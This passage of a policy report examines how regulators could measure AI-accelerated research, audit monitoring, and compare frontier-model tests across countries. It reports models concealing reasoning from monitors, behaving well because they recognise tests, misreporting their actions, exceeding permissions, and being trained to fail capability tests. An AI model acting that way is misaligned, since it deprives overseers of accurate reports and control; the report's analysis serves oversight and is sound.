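Suppose the baseline is 12 points a year, or one point a month, and a company's best model scores 100 on January 1. If progress stays on trend, the best model on April 1 will score 103. To cross the threshold, it would have to score 115. A score of 110 would mean progress was 3.3 times as fast as the trend, which is not enough.

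| Pace compared with trend | Duration | Points gained | Extra progress | Does the rule fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 months | 12 | None | No |
| 5 times | 3 months | 15 | 1 year | Yes |
| 2 times | 12 months | 24 | 1 year | No |
| 4 times | 12 months | 48 | 3 years | No |

The last row shows a serious gap, because a company could move at four times the trend for a whole year, gaining three extra years of progress, without ever crossing the threshold. Regulators could close this gap by limiting extra progress itself, so that the rule applies once a company gains one extra year of progress within any period of up to twelve months. A company at five times the trend would still cross the threshold after three months, one at four times after four months, and one at twice the trend after twelve. However, this rule would be stricter than OpenAI's own wording, so regulators could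 no longer say that all three companies had already accepted it.

### Applying the rule to Anthropic

Anterola and colleagues applied their rule to Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 when it came out 134 days earlier, so scores were rising by about 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year, which they calculated from two Claude models from March 2024 and February 2025. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold. Because the baseline uses only two models, an error of one point in each score could move the ratio to anywhere between 2.4 and 3.0. Mythos Preview would still be below the threshold, but an error of that size could change the result in a closer case.

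METR staff later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Even the top of that range is far below five. But a year at 1.9 times the earlier trend gives about eleven months of extra progress, so Anthropic would be very close to the limit under the alternative rule.

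The choice of benchmarks and models makes a large difference. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anterola and colleagues cite research that found the choice of benchmarks had little effect on the pace of progress. Even so, a range from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold is too wide to support a legal threshold. Anthropic also chooses its own benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's public ones. A common rule would need a fixed set of benchmarks and someone outside the companies to run them.

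The rule can also detect acceleration only after it has happened. By the time a company has moved at five times the trend for three months, it has made fifteen months' progress, and it can use the resulting model to speed up its next one. Anterola and colleagues see this delay as a reason for every company to accept the rule, since it will not trigger too early, but the late warning is a weakness for the public.

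Measuring from release dates can delay the warning further. If a company gained 15 points in three months but waited another month before releasing the model, its measured pace would fall from 5 to 3.75 times the trend. Regulators should therefore count from the day staff could first use the model. Unreleased models matter for METR's estimate too. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models rule out one possible reading of the public models alone, which is that progress was steady apart from one jump at Mythos.

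A rise in scores also does not show which model caused it, or whether AI caused it at all. A larger training run or more staff could have the same effect. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

This uncertainty makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, which compares its progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast, not twice as fast. In its August risk report, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review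 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in November, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Anterola and colleagues suggest that regulators could act on faster progress whatever its cause, because it makes cyber attack, biological misuse and other risks harder to manage. That would avoid most of this dispute, but regulators would have to remove the words "a model causing" from the common threshold.

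### How much of the research AI leads

A regulator that wants earlier warning could look at how companies do their research instead of waiting for the results. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which presents the figure, also reports how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), staff drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records,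 Slack messages and other documents. Claude then studied how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work measured, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

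The index measures something different from the five-times threshold. If Claude completed its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with tasks it does not lead, or smaller, if researchers still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic's own policy notes that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

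The index is still useful because it rose so quickly. A regulator that had seen the share reach 5% or 10% in the spring could have sent in evaluators then, months before METR arrived. The main problem is that Claude rates Claude. If it wrongly gave "leads" to one in ten of the tasks it did not lead, and missed none that it did lead, the true share would be about 18%. A regulator could have people re-rate a random sample of a few hundred tasks and use the results to correct the share.

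Staff opinions are not a reliable measure of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were about four times as productive with Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the model was very unlikely to be as useful as having everyone work four times faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes collecting more objective data, including how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert the work they are given. If companies reported these figures in the same form, regulators could compare firms without first agreeing on a benchmark.

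### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, just as a driver slows down near a speed camera. This problem weakens evidence about a model's tendencies but mostly doesn't affect capability tests. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated. This raises the concern that it behaved well partly to pass OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want.

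Suppose a regulator runs 300 tests and the model never misbehaves. If the model treated the tests as real work, the regulator could be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time. If it recognised 270 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 would be informative, and the regulator could be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 10%.

Models are also difficult to compare when they can recognise tests. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the tests, its measured rate of rule-breaking is 4%. If its successor follows the same pattern but recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 1%, and a company could honestly report a fourfold improvement although behaviour in real work has not changed.

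A common standard should therefore require companies to publish, alongside their test results, an estimate of how often the model recognised that it was being tested. Testers could also build tests from real company tasks and compare the results with what monitors find in everyday use. Reading the model's written reasoning can help detect this recognition, but not reliably. According to Transformer, OpenAI found Astra much harder to monitor than earlier models and able to keep incriminating information out of its visible reasoning. Until testers can estimate well how often models recognise tests, regulators should treat a bad result as strong evidence and a good one as weak evidence.

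### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had done and at asking permission before continuing with tasks. It sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, adds that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help. A capability score would therefore have missed the decline in its behaviour.

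The decision reflects well on OpenAI's process, but no other company or regulator has a standard that would have required it. The state laws and the EU Code let companies set their own limits, and none specifies how often a model may deceive its users or exceed its permissions. A rival could lawfully have released a model with the same results if its own framework allowed it.

Comparing a model with its predecessor, which was part of OpenAI's reasoning, would not work as a shared standard. Suppose one company's old model exceeded its permissions in 1% of tasks and its new one does so in 2%, while another company's rate has fallen from 6% to 4%. The first company's new model would fail and the second's would pass, even though the second's oversteps twice as often.

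Regulators could give every model the same thousand realistic tasks and count how often it acts without permission and how often it misreports what it has done. They could set a maximum for each count, with a lower one for irreversible actions. Testers would have to replace the tasks regularly, or models would learn to recognise them.

### Rules for development and internal use

On October 12, 2026, UK AISI set out the technical practices it considers most urgently needed in frontier AI development. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems, especially as risks now emerge during development. AISI plans to work with companies and others on best practice, drawing on its work with its American counterpart, CAISSI. That best practice could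 later inform formal standards, but AISI does not want to impose requirements.

Voluntary guidance is easier to revise than law, which is useful while the techniques are still new. But a careless company can ignore it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament, notes that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release. The ten gaps it lists in the UK's rules include weak controls on internal use, training and containment, a lack of independent checks, and a lack of powers to halt a model.

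A shared rule could start by treating the first use of a model inside the company as a kind of release, with its own safety assessment. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra included a similar step, an alignment evaluation that could block the model before staff began to use it. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, and to share with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details they could not publish. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) examines how these two promises fit together.

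By default, California receives summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models every three months. If a company were progressing at five times the normal pace, it would make fifteen months' worth of normal progress between reports. It would be better to require a report whenever staff begin using a new leading model, and keep the quarterly summary as a minimum.

The rule would also have to cover monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In August 2026 Anthropic's live monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents, or about 0.002%. A second system checks completed work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week, of which staff review around 50. These figures do not measure how much the monitors missed. An auditor could estimate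 that by planting harmless imitations of forbidden actions among the agents' normal work and counting how many the monitors caught. As with customer checks, the auditor would need about 300 varied imitations, all caught, to show a miss rate below 1%. AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops, so companies should repeat the test for each new leading model.

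Monitoring is of limited use if nobody can stop the model in time. At a billion decisions a month, a ten-minute delay would allow over 220,000 further actions, though nearly all would be harmless. A common rule could set a maximum time for halting every copy of a model and withdrawing its access to other systems, and require companies to practise doing so. It should also specify who can give the order and what the company must fix before restarting. AISI followed much the same procedure after agents in one of its tests acted against real people in August. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then resumed most of its testing around the start of October, once it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests.

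Outside audits would show whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey's sample was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. A regulator that read only Anthropic's summary would have reached the right conclusion without knowing how weak the survey evidence was.

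Companies could also employ internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes staff who report directly to the board and have unrestricted access to company information, which lets them check more deeply and more often than most outsiders can. They still work for the company, so a regulator would need outside auditors too. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk teams have.

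Auditors with extensive access may still be unable to share what they find. METR had such access for its autumn study, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a fair reason to withhold it from the public, since publishing it could speed up the race that worries regulators, but a poor reason to withhold it from a regulator. In the United States, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the federal government receive regular, confidential information about the automation of AI research. Under a common rule, each participating regulator could receive the auditors' full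 report in confidence, and the public could receive a shorter version. Companies would then need only one audit, but they would have to trust several governments with their research secrets.

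## Making tests in different countries give comparable results

In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore tested one AI model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same primary-school maths problems. Singapore's score was 89.9%, Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%, although all three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had extracted answers from the model's text differently and allowed it different lengths of reasoning. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

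The institutes deliberately used different prompts when they gave the model a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The model scored 73.3 when Britain gave it basic instructions and 77.5 when Singapore added four examples. It scored 82.7 with instructions that the United States had spent time improving and that asked for step-by-step reasoning. If a law had set a threshold of 80 on this test, the model would have crossed it only in the United States.

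### NAAIMES and its joint tests

The three institutes were running a pilot for a network that now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and narrowed its focus to the science of testing. The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

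The second joint exercise, which AISI dates to February 2025, covered ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran them on two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English.

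An AI model also graded the answers, and its grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. If all the wrong grades in Japanese were too lenient, a machine-graded score of 80% should have been about 61%. A common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

Human grading also depends on where the graders are. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers, and one prompt meant to test respect for copyright was about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada.

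The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. On average, one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. Each model attempted each task only once, so chance could move a score by about 8 percentage points in either direction, and small differences between languages mean little.

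One AI grader disagreed with people on 15–36% of these tasks, depending on the language, and another disagreed on 23–41%. They were usually too lenient, but both were too strict in Mandarin. The same grader can therefore raise a model's score in one language and lower it in another. In a separate study cited by *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), AI graders judged the same content in different languages, and their agreement averaged about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

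A model can also get a good safety score because it isn't capable enough to complete a harmful task. On tasks involving sensitive information, one model's safety score was 8 points better in Farsi than in English. Canada's testers concluded that the model was worse at using the translated tools, so it often failed to finish the harmful task. They expect it to become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improves.

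### What the cyber tests found

The third exercise also included the network's only joint cyber tests. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The other two were UK AISI and Australia. The three members gave two models with downloadable weights ten attempts at each of 119 hacking puzzles, and changed one setting at a time.

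Most changes had little effect. Rewording the prompt made no significant difference, and neither did removing a tool, because the models found workarounds. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random clearly worsened one model's results but not the other's.

These results are reassuring only for weak models. On Cybench, the harder of the two sets of puzzles, both models succeeded in about a tenth of attempts or fewer. Stronger models make better use of a large token budget, as AISI found on its simulated company network, so regulators should not adopt a 2.5-million-token limit based on this exercise. Seah and colleagues recommend finding the point where extra tokens stop helping before each new evaluation.

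Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One puzzle's prompt gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A regulator who saw only the final score would have attributed those failures to the model.

Two institutes can report different scores even when they get identical results. On the easier set of puzzles, each model had mixed results on about half the tasks, solving them in some attempts but not in others. If a model succeeds 20% of the time on every task, one institute could report its average success rate, 20%, and another could report the share of tasks it solves at least once in ten attempts, about 89%.

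### Singapore and South Korea test the same agents

Two members, Singapore and South Korea, later studied how much results vary when institutes agree on the test but build their own software to run it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve office tasks, such as sending another company a summary of a meeting without revealing that the agent's own company is considering suing it. Each country designed six of the tasks, and each institute ran every task ten times on each of three models. They used the same grading criteria and AI grader, but differed in some of the tools, in how the simulated user talked to the agent, and in when they stopped a long run.

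The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely.

| Tasks designed by | Model | Singapore's result | South Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two countries' results are less than 5 points apart, although Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce. In the sixth, Model B on Singapore's tasks, the results differ by 23 points, almost entirely because the model completed fewer tasks correctly in South Korea's setup. Model B handled data safely in nearly every run in both countries.

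Other measures agree less well. On South Korea's tasks, Singapore found that Model B met the most criteria for correct work (93.5%, against 86.4% for Model A), while South Korea found that Model A did (90.2%, against 84.5% for Model B). A rule that applied only to the most capable model would therefore have covered Model B in Singapore and Model A in South Korea.

Some of the difference comes from which runs the institutes counted. Singapore excluded 17 runs of South Korea's tasks that reached its 60-step limit, five of them by Model B. If it had counted those five as failures, Model B's result would have been 33.3% instead of 36.4%, closer to South Korea's 31.7%.

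### What a shared protocol must fix

Results can differ because of how the model is set up before the test. Companies that host the same model may run it with less numerical precision or let it read less text at once, which can change its abilities. Its safeguards may also be on or off. Developers often give the US testing centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. If another institute tests the public version, it may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

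The checklist below combines the lessons of the joint exercises with the settings that NAAIMES recommends recording.

| Setting | What the protocol must fix | What the report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and who hosts it | Version, host, test date and any known reduction in precision |
| Safeguards | On, off, or a separate test of each | Which were active, and any attempts to bypass them |
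| Prompts | How much time and which practice questions testers may use to improve them | The final wording and what testers tried before |
| Tools | The tools available, internet access and a check that every task is solvable | Faults found and how many runs they affected |
| Token budget | A limit beyond which extra tokens no longer help | The limit, and the share of runs that reached it |
| Number of trials | A minimum, and how to combine the results | Every run, including excluded ones, with a margin of error |
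| Language | Which languages to test, and whose laws and customs apply | A separate score for each language |
| Grading | The same criteria and grader, checked by people on a sample | How often people disagreed with the grader, and in which direction |
| Missed risks | How to score a run that fails before the dangerous step | How many runs never reached that step |

The protocol should be strictest about grading and allow prompts to vary. Identical prompts can be unfair, because wording that suits one model may hide another's abilities. When regulators judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, they want to know the most it can do, so it makes more sense to give every institute the same time to improve its prompts than to require the same wording.

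Testers who improve their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score will overstate the model's general ability. The network therefore suggests using about 70–80% of the questions for practice and 20–30% for the final test. This works for large question banks, but Cybench has only 40 tasks. Using 30% for the final test would mean twelve tasks, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 28 points in either direction. A simulated company network can't be divided, so testers would need a second one to practise on.

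### What the network has agreed

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should:

- decide in advance what a test is for;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- match the test conditions to its purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its everyday use;
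- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each test separately;
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
- state the uncertainty and make tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

These eight principles are sound, but they contain no numbers. The three institutes in the pilot could have followed all of them and still reported reading scores more than 9 points apart.

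The members left five questions open: whether tests should start from a theory of how an ability leads to harm, what to prioritise when money and staff are short, what information to share, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone. The questions about theories of harm and information sharing matter most for the dangers regulators have in common. Regulators can't tell from a score when to act unless they have a theory of how the ability leads to harm, and institutes can't check one another's most sensitive tests without rules on sharing.

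UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists papers that members had published on three of these questions by July: Singapore's on testing whole systems, France's on priorities, and Canada's on sharing. The announcement lists none on theories of harm or report templates.

That month, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*. It explains how outside testers can choose an existing test, set it up, run it and find mistakes. It is much more specific than the February list. For example, testers should record the exact version of their code, keep full logs, try a small run first, and check a sample of the AI grader's decisions against human ones.

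The document covers only tests that a computer can grade, such as multiple-choice questions and written answers scored against set criteria. It leaves out most of the evidence regulators need for the three shared dangers:

- **Cyber attack:** simulated attacks by AI agents are out of scope, although much of the advice also applies to them.
- **Biological misuse:** the document covers automated knowledge tests, but excludes trials that compare people with and without a model, and assessments that need specialist judgement.
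- **Loss of control:** tests of how a model tends to behave are out of scope.
- **Safeguards:** attempts to break them are out of scope for all three dangers.

It also gives no guidance on interpreting results, which is the step where a regulator would compare a score with a threshold.

The joint exercises have a similar gap. None tested biological abilities, and the cyber puzzles are far easier than the attacks leading models can now complete. The exercises on agents came closest to testing for loss of control. In one run of a Singaporean task, an agent revealed confidential risk flags to a customer and then reported that it had not. But those exercises were about fraud and privacy, and were not designed to show whether a model would evade human control. The network plans to work on agents next, so it may close the cyber gap first.

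Members may also want different things from the network. NIST promises in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the US centre will keep advocating for American interests there. Differing aims need not stop members from agreeing on how to count successful runs, but they could make it harder to agree on secret tests.

### Comparing results from secret tests

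The pilot institutes found their mistake because they could read one another's code and logs. Institutes can't share biological or cyber tests so freely, since the questions may help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. Canada's paper recommends "selective disclosure", in which testers explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous data and ways around safeguards. Regulators could go further in four ways, but none of the joint exercises has tried them on secret material.

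The simplest way to share results is to exchange scores alone. Suppose one regulator tells another that a model completed 40% of a classified cyber test. The second regulator learns something about the model, but knows too little about the test to judge whether 40% is alarming or whether the test worked properly. It would help a great deal to send a completed checklist with the score, covering the token budget, the number of runs and the state of the safeguards. These details are rarely secret, even when the questions are.

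Regulators can compare scores from different tests, without revealing their questions to each other, by running the tests on the same reference models. Suppose two regulators run their own secret tests on the same four older models, which score 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% on the first test and 5%, 15%, 35% and 60% on the second. A new model then scores 60% on the first test, halfway between the top two reference models. The second regulator could expect the new model to score halfway between the same two models on its own test, or about 48%.

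This method assumes that the tests measure the same abilities. Both tests rank the four models in the same order, but two unrelated tests would do so by chance one time in 24, so regulators need more than four models, including some strong ones. A model with downloadable weights makes a convenient reference because nobody can change it unnoticed, but the best one that AISI had tested by July failed a simulated attack that leading models could already complete. For stronger references, companies would have to keep unchanged older versions of their closed models available to regulators.

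A sealed test set is software that lets one regulator run another's test without seeing the questions. The regulator running it chooses the model version and the number of runs, so it can check whether the reported score is repeatable, but not whether the questions are sensible or the grading is right. An error in the test, such as a wrong file name, would give the same wrong result in both countries.

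If the model runs on its developer's servers, the questions in a sealed test pass through them, so the developer could see a test that the second regulator can't. To prevent this, the developer would have to run the model on isolated computers that it can't monitor, or give the regulator a copy of the model.

Visiting testers can check the most. Experts from one country, with the necessary security clearance, would go to the other's laboratory, read the questions and transcripts, watch some runs and report their conclusion to their government. If they closely examined 30 of 300 questions, chosen at random, and found no serious faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the 300 had serious faults. Only a small group would see the test, but the visitors' government would have to trust their judgement without seeing the evidence, and few countries have suitable experts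 to send.

Regulators could run reference models whenever a test changes and send visitors once to examine each new test. After that, scores and completed checklists should be enough for most models. A result close to a threshold would justify a more intrusive check, either a sealed rerun or another visit.

### Training to the test

One objection to shared tests is that a company can mislead every government that uses them by preparing its model for one set of questions. Using a different test in each country would make this more difficult, but the scores would be harder to compare.

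Companies want high scores on most benchmarks, but they have a reason to want low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, because a high score may bring extra safeguards or delay a release. A company that knows the questions could train its model to fail or refuse them while leaving the underlying ability intact. Accidental exposure to test material usually raises scores instead, as when GPT-6 Astra completed a hacking task by recalling a flaw that was already public. A regulator should therefore be suspicious of unexpectedly high or low scores.

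Held-out questions, which companies have never seen, can expose both problems. Suppose a model answers 40% of 200 old questions correctly and 55% of 200 new ones of equal difficulty. Chance would rarely produce a 15-point gap, so the result suggests that the model learned to fail the old questions. To distinguish a 5-point gap from chance, the regulator would need about 750 questions in each set.

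This comparison fails if a company trains its model to do badly on a whole subject, because the scores on old and new questions would both fall. A low score may also be genuine, because some companies might remove dangerous biology from the training data, a useful safeguard that should lower the score. To tell the difference, testers could briefly retrain a copy of the model on related material and see whether the ability returns unusually quickly, but they would need deeper access than most companies now give.

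Once a regulator has tested a model on a company's servers, it should also assume that the company could have seen the questions. If ten institutes each wrote 30 questions, and each model were tested on a random 100 of the 300, about 33 of the questions for a company's second model would already have appeared in the test of its first. Retiring every question after use would avoid this, but the 300 questions would last for only three models. Simulated networks would be much more expensive to replace than written questions.

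The institutes could share that work. They would agree on the subjects, difficulty and grading, and each would write its own questions to that standard. A company would have to prepare for ten sets of questions, but regulators could still compare the results. The institutes could publish retired questions that are safe to release so outsiders could check them for errors. Each time they changed the questions, they would rerun the reference models, because otherwise a harder set could make the next model look less dangerous than the last.

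## Accepting another regulator's assessment

Two governments that run the same test in the same way can understand each other's results, but that doesn't mean either may use the other's result in place of its own. The frontier AI laws of the EU, California and New York contain no clause that lets a regulator accept a foreign regulator's assessment of a model instead of making one itself. A few weaker provisions come close, and regulators of aircraft and derivatives have relied on foreign assessments for years.

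### Five ways to share evidence

The table runs roughly from the route that costs a regulator least control to the one that costs it most.

| Route | What the regulator accepts | What it gives up | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common file format | The same document that other regulators receive | Its own forms | Every judgement, including whether the tests were any good |
| Reliance on test results | Another body's measurements | Some of its own testing | Its threshold, and the power to test again |
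| Equivalence finding | Compliance with a foreign rule | Day-to-day control over how officials apply that rule | The power to set conditions and to withdraw the finding |
| Mutual recognition | Tests or certificates from bodies that another government supervises | The right to demand a second test as a matter of routine | Its own rules, and any exceptions it negotiated |
| Shared standard with a presumption of compliance | Proof that a company meets the standard | Part of the drafting, and the easier side of the burden of proof | Enforcement, and the choice of whether to adopt the standard |

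A common format for evaluation reports could come soonest. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, proposes that regulators agree on the minimum contents of a report: the model version, who tested it and with what access, how the testers drew out its abilities, the statistics, the dangers covered and the known limitations. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then read a report written for Brussels and decide whether it was good enough to accept. The regulators would not have to agree on how safe a model should be, or even on how to test it.

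The format could also include a company's safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests building safety cases from modules that a company selects for each jurisdiction. A company would send the module on harmful manipulation to the EU, for instance, but not to California, whose law doesn't cover that risk. But testers still lack standard methods, so a file could follow the format and still contain a bad test.

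Relying on another regulator's results would save more work. *Looking ahead* (2025), an Oxford paper on cooperation between the EU AI Office and UK AISI, includes the option of aligning their methods so that each could recognise the other's risk measurements while tailoring its own thresholds. Governments already do something similar for ordinary laboratories. National accreditation bodies that sign two international arrangements, known as IAF and ILAC, accept one another's checks on laboratories and certifiers. The World Internet Conference gives countries credit for signing when it scores their readiness for cross-border AI enforcement. Signing shows that a country has a working system for checking laboratories in general, but not that any of those laboratories can test a frontier model.

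### What EU law allows

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces Article 55 of the AI Act, which gives a company three ways to show compliance. It can rely on the Code of Practice until the EU has a harmonised standard. Once that standard exists, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. A company that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses.

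The last option leaves some room for foreign evidence. A company that had not signed the Code could send the Commission a full report from UK AISI as proof that the required testing was done. The Commission could accept the report but would not have to. A company that had signed might name a foreign government's institute as the independent evaluator that the Code usually requires, and the AI Office would again judge whether that was good enough.

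A harmonised standard would do more, because it would shift the burden of proof. European standards bodies can adopt an international standard as their own, so in principle one text could support a presumption of compliance in the EU and also guide companies elsewhere. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that both states require large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks. Neither state, however, presumes that a company following such a standard complies with its law. A harmonised standard may also take a long time to arrive. Christoph noted in February 2026 that the European bodies were working mainly on standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and not on general-purpose models.

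The AI Act's one explicit recognition clause has the same limit. Under *Article 39*, as published by the European Commission, an assessment body in a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of a European one. The article is in the chapter on high-risk systems, where accredited bodies check some products before sale. The chapter on general-purpose models has no such bodies, so it gives a foreign body no European assessment work to take on. *Recital 127*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains the reasoning behind the clause and urges the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. A future agreement could include frontier models, but the EU would probably have to amend the Act to give that agreement the same effect.

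The European Commission's *Article 92* is less conspicuous but may be more useful for now. It allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient. A thorough foreign report could provide enough information that the Office wouldn't need to run its own compliance test, and this wouldn't require a treaty. However good the report is, the Office can still open an evaluation on a separate ground, to investigate systemic risks.

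The Commission's detailed rules of July 2026 show how thorough such a report would have to be. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand any level of access that the company's own employees have, including access to the model's weights and the systems that host it. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't watch the test. A foreign institute that tested the same model through an ordinary customer connection would offer much weaker evidence.

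The same rules make it harder for regulators to share an assessor. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert has had a contract with any model provider in at least the past twelve months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the people who know most about testing frontier models have usually learned by working with the companies. Experts must also keep what they learn confidential, so they could not simply hand their findings to another government.

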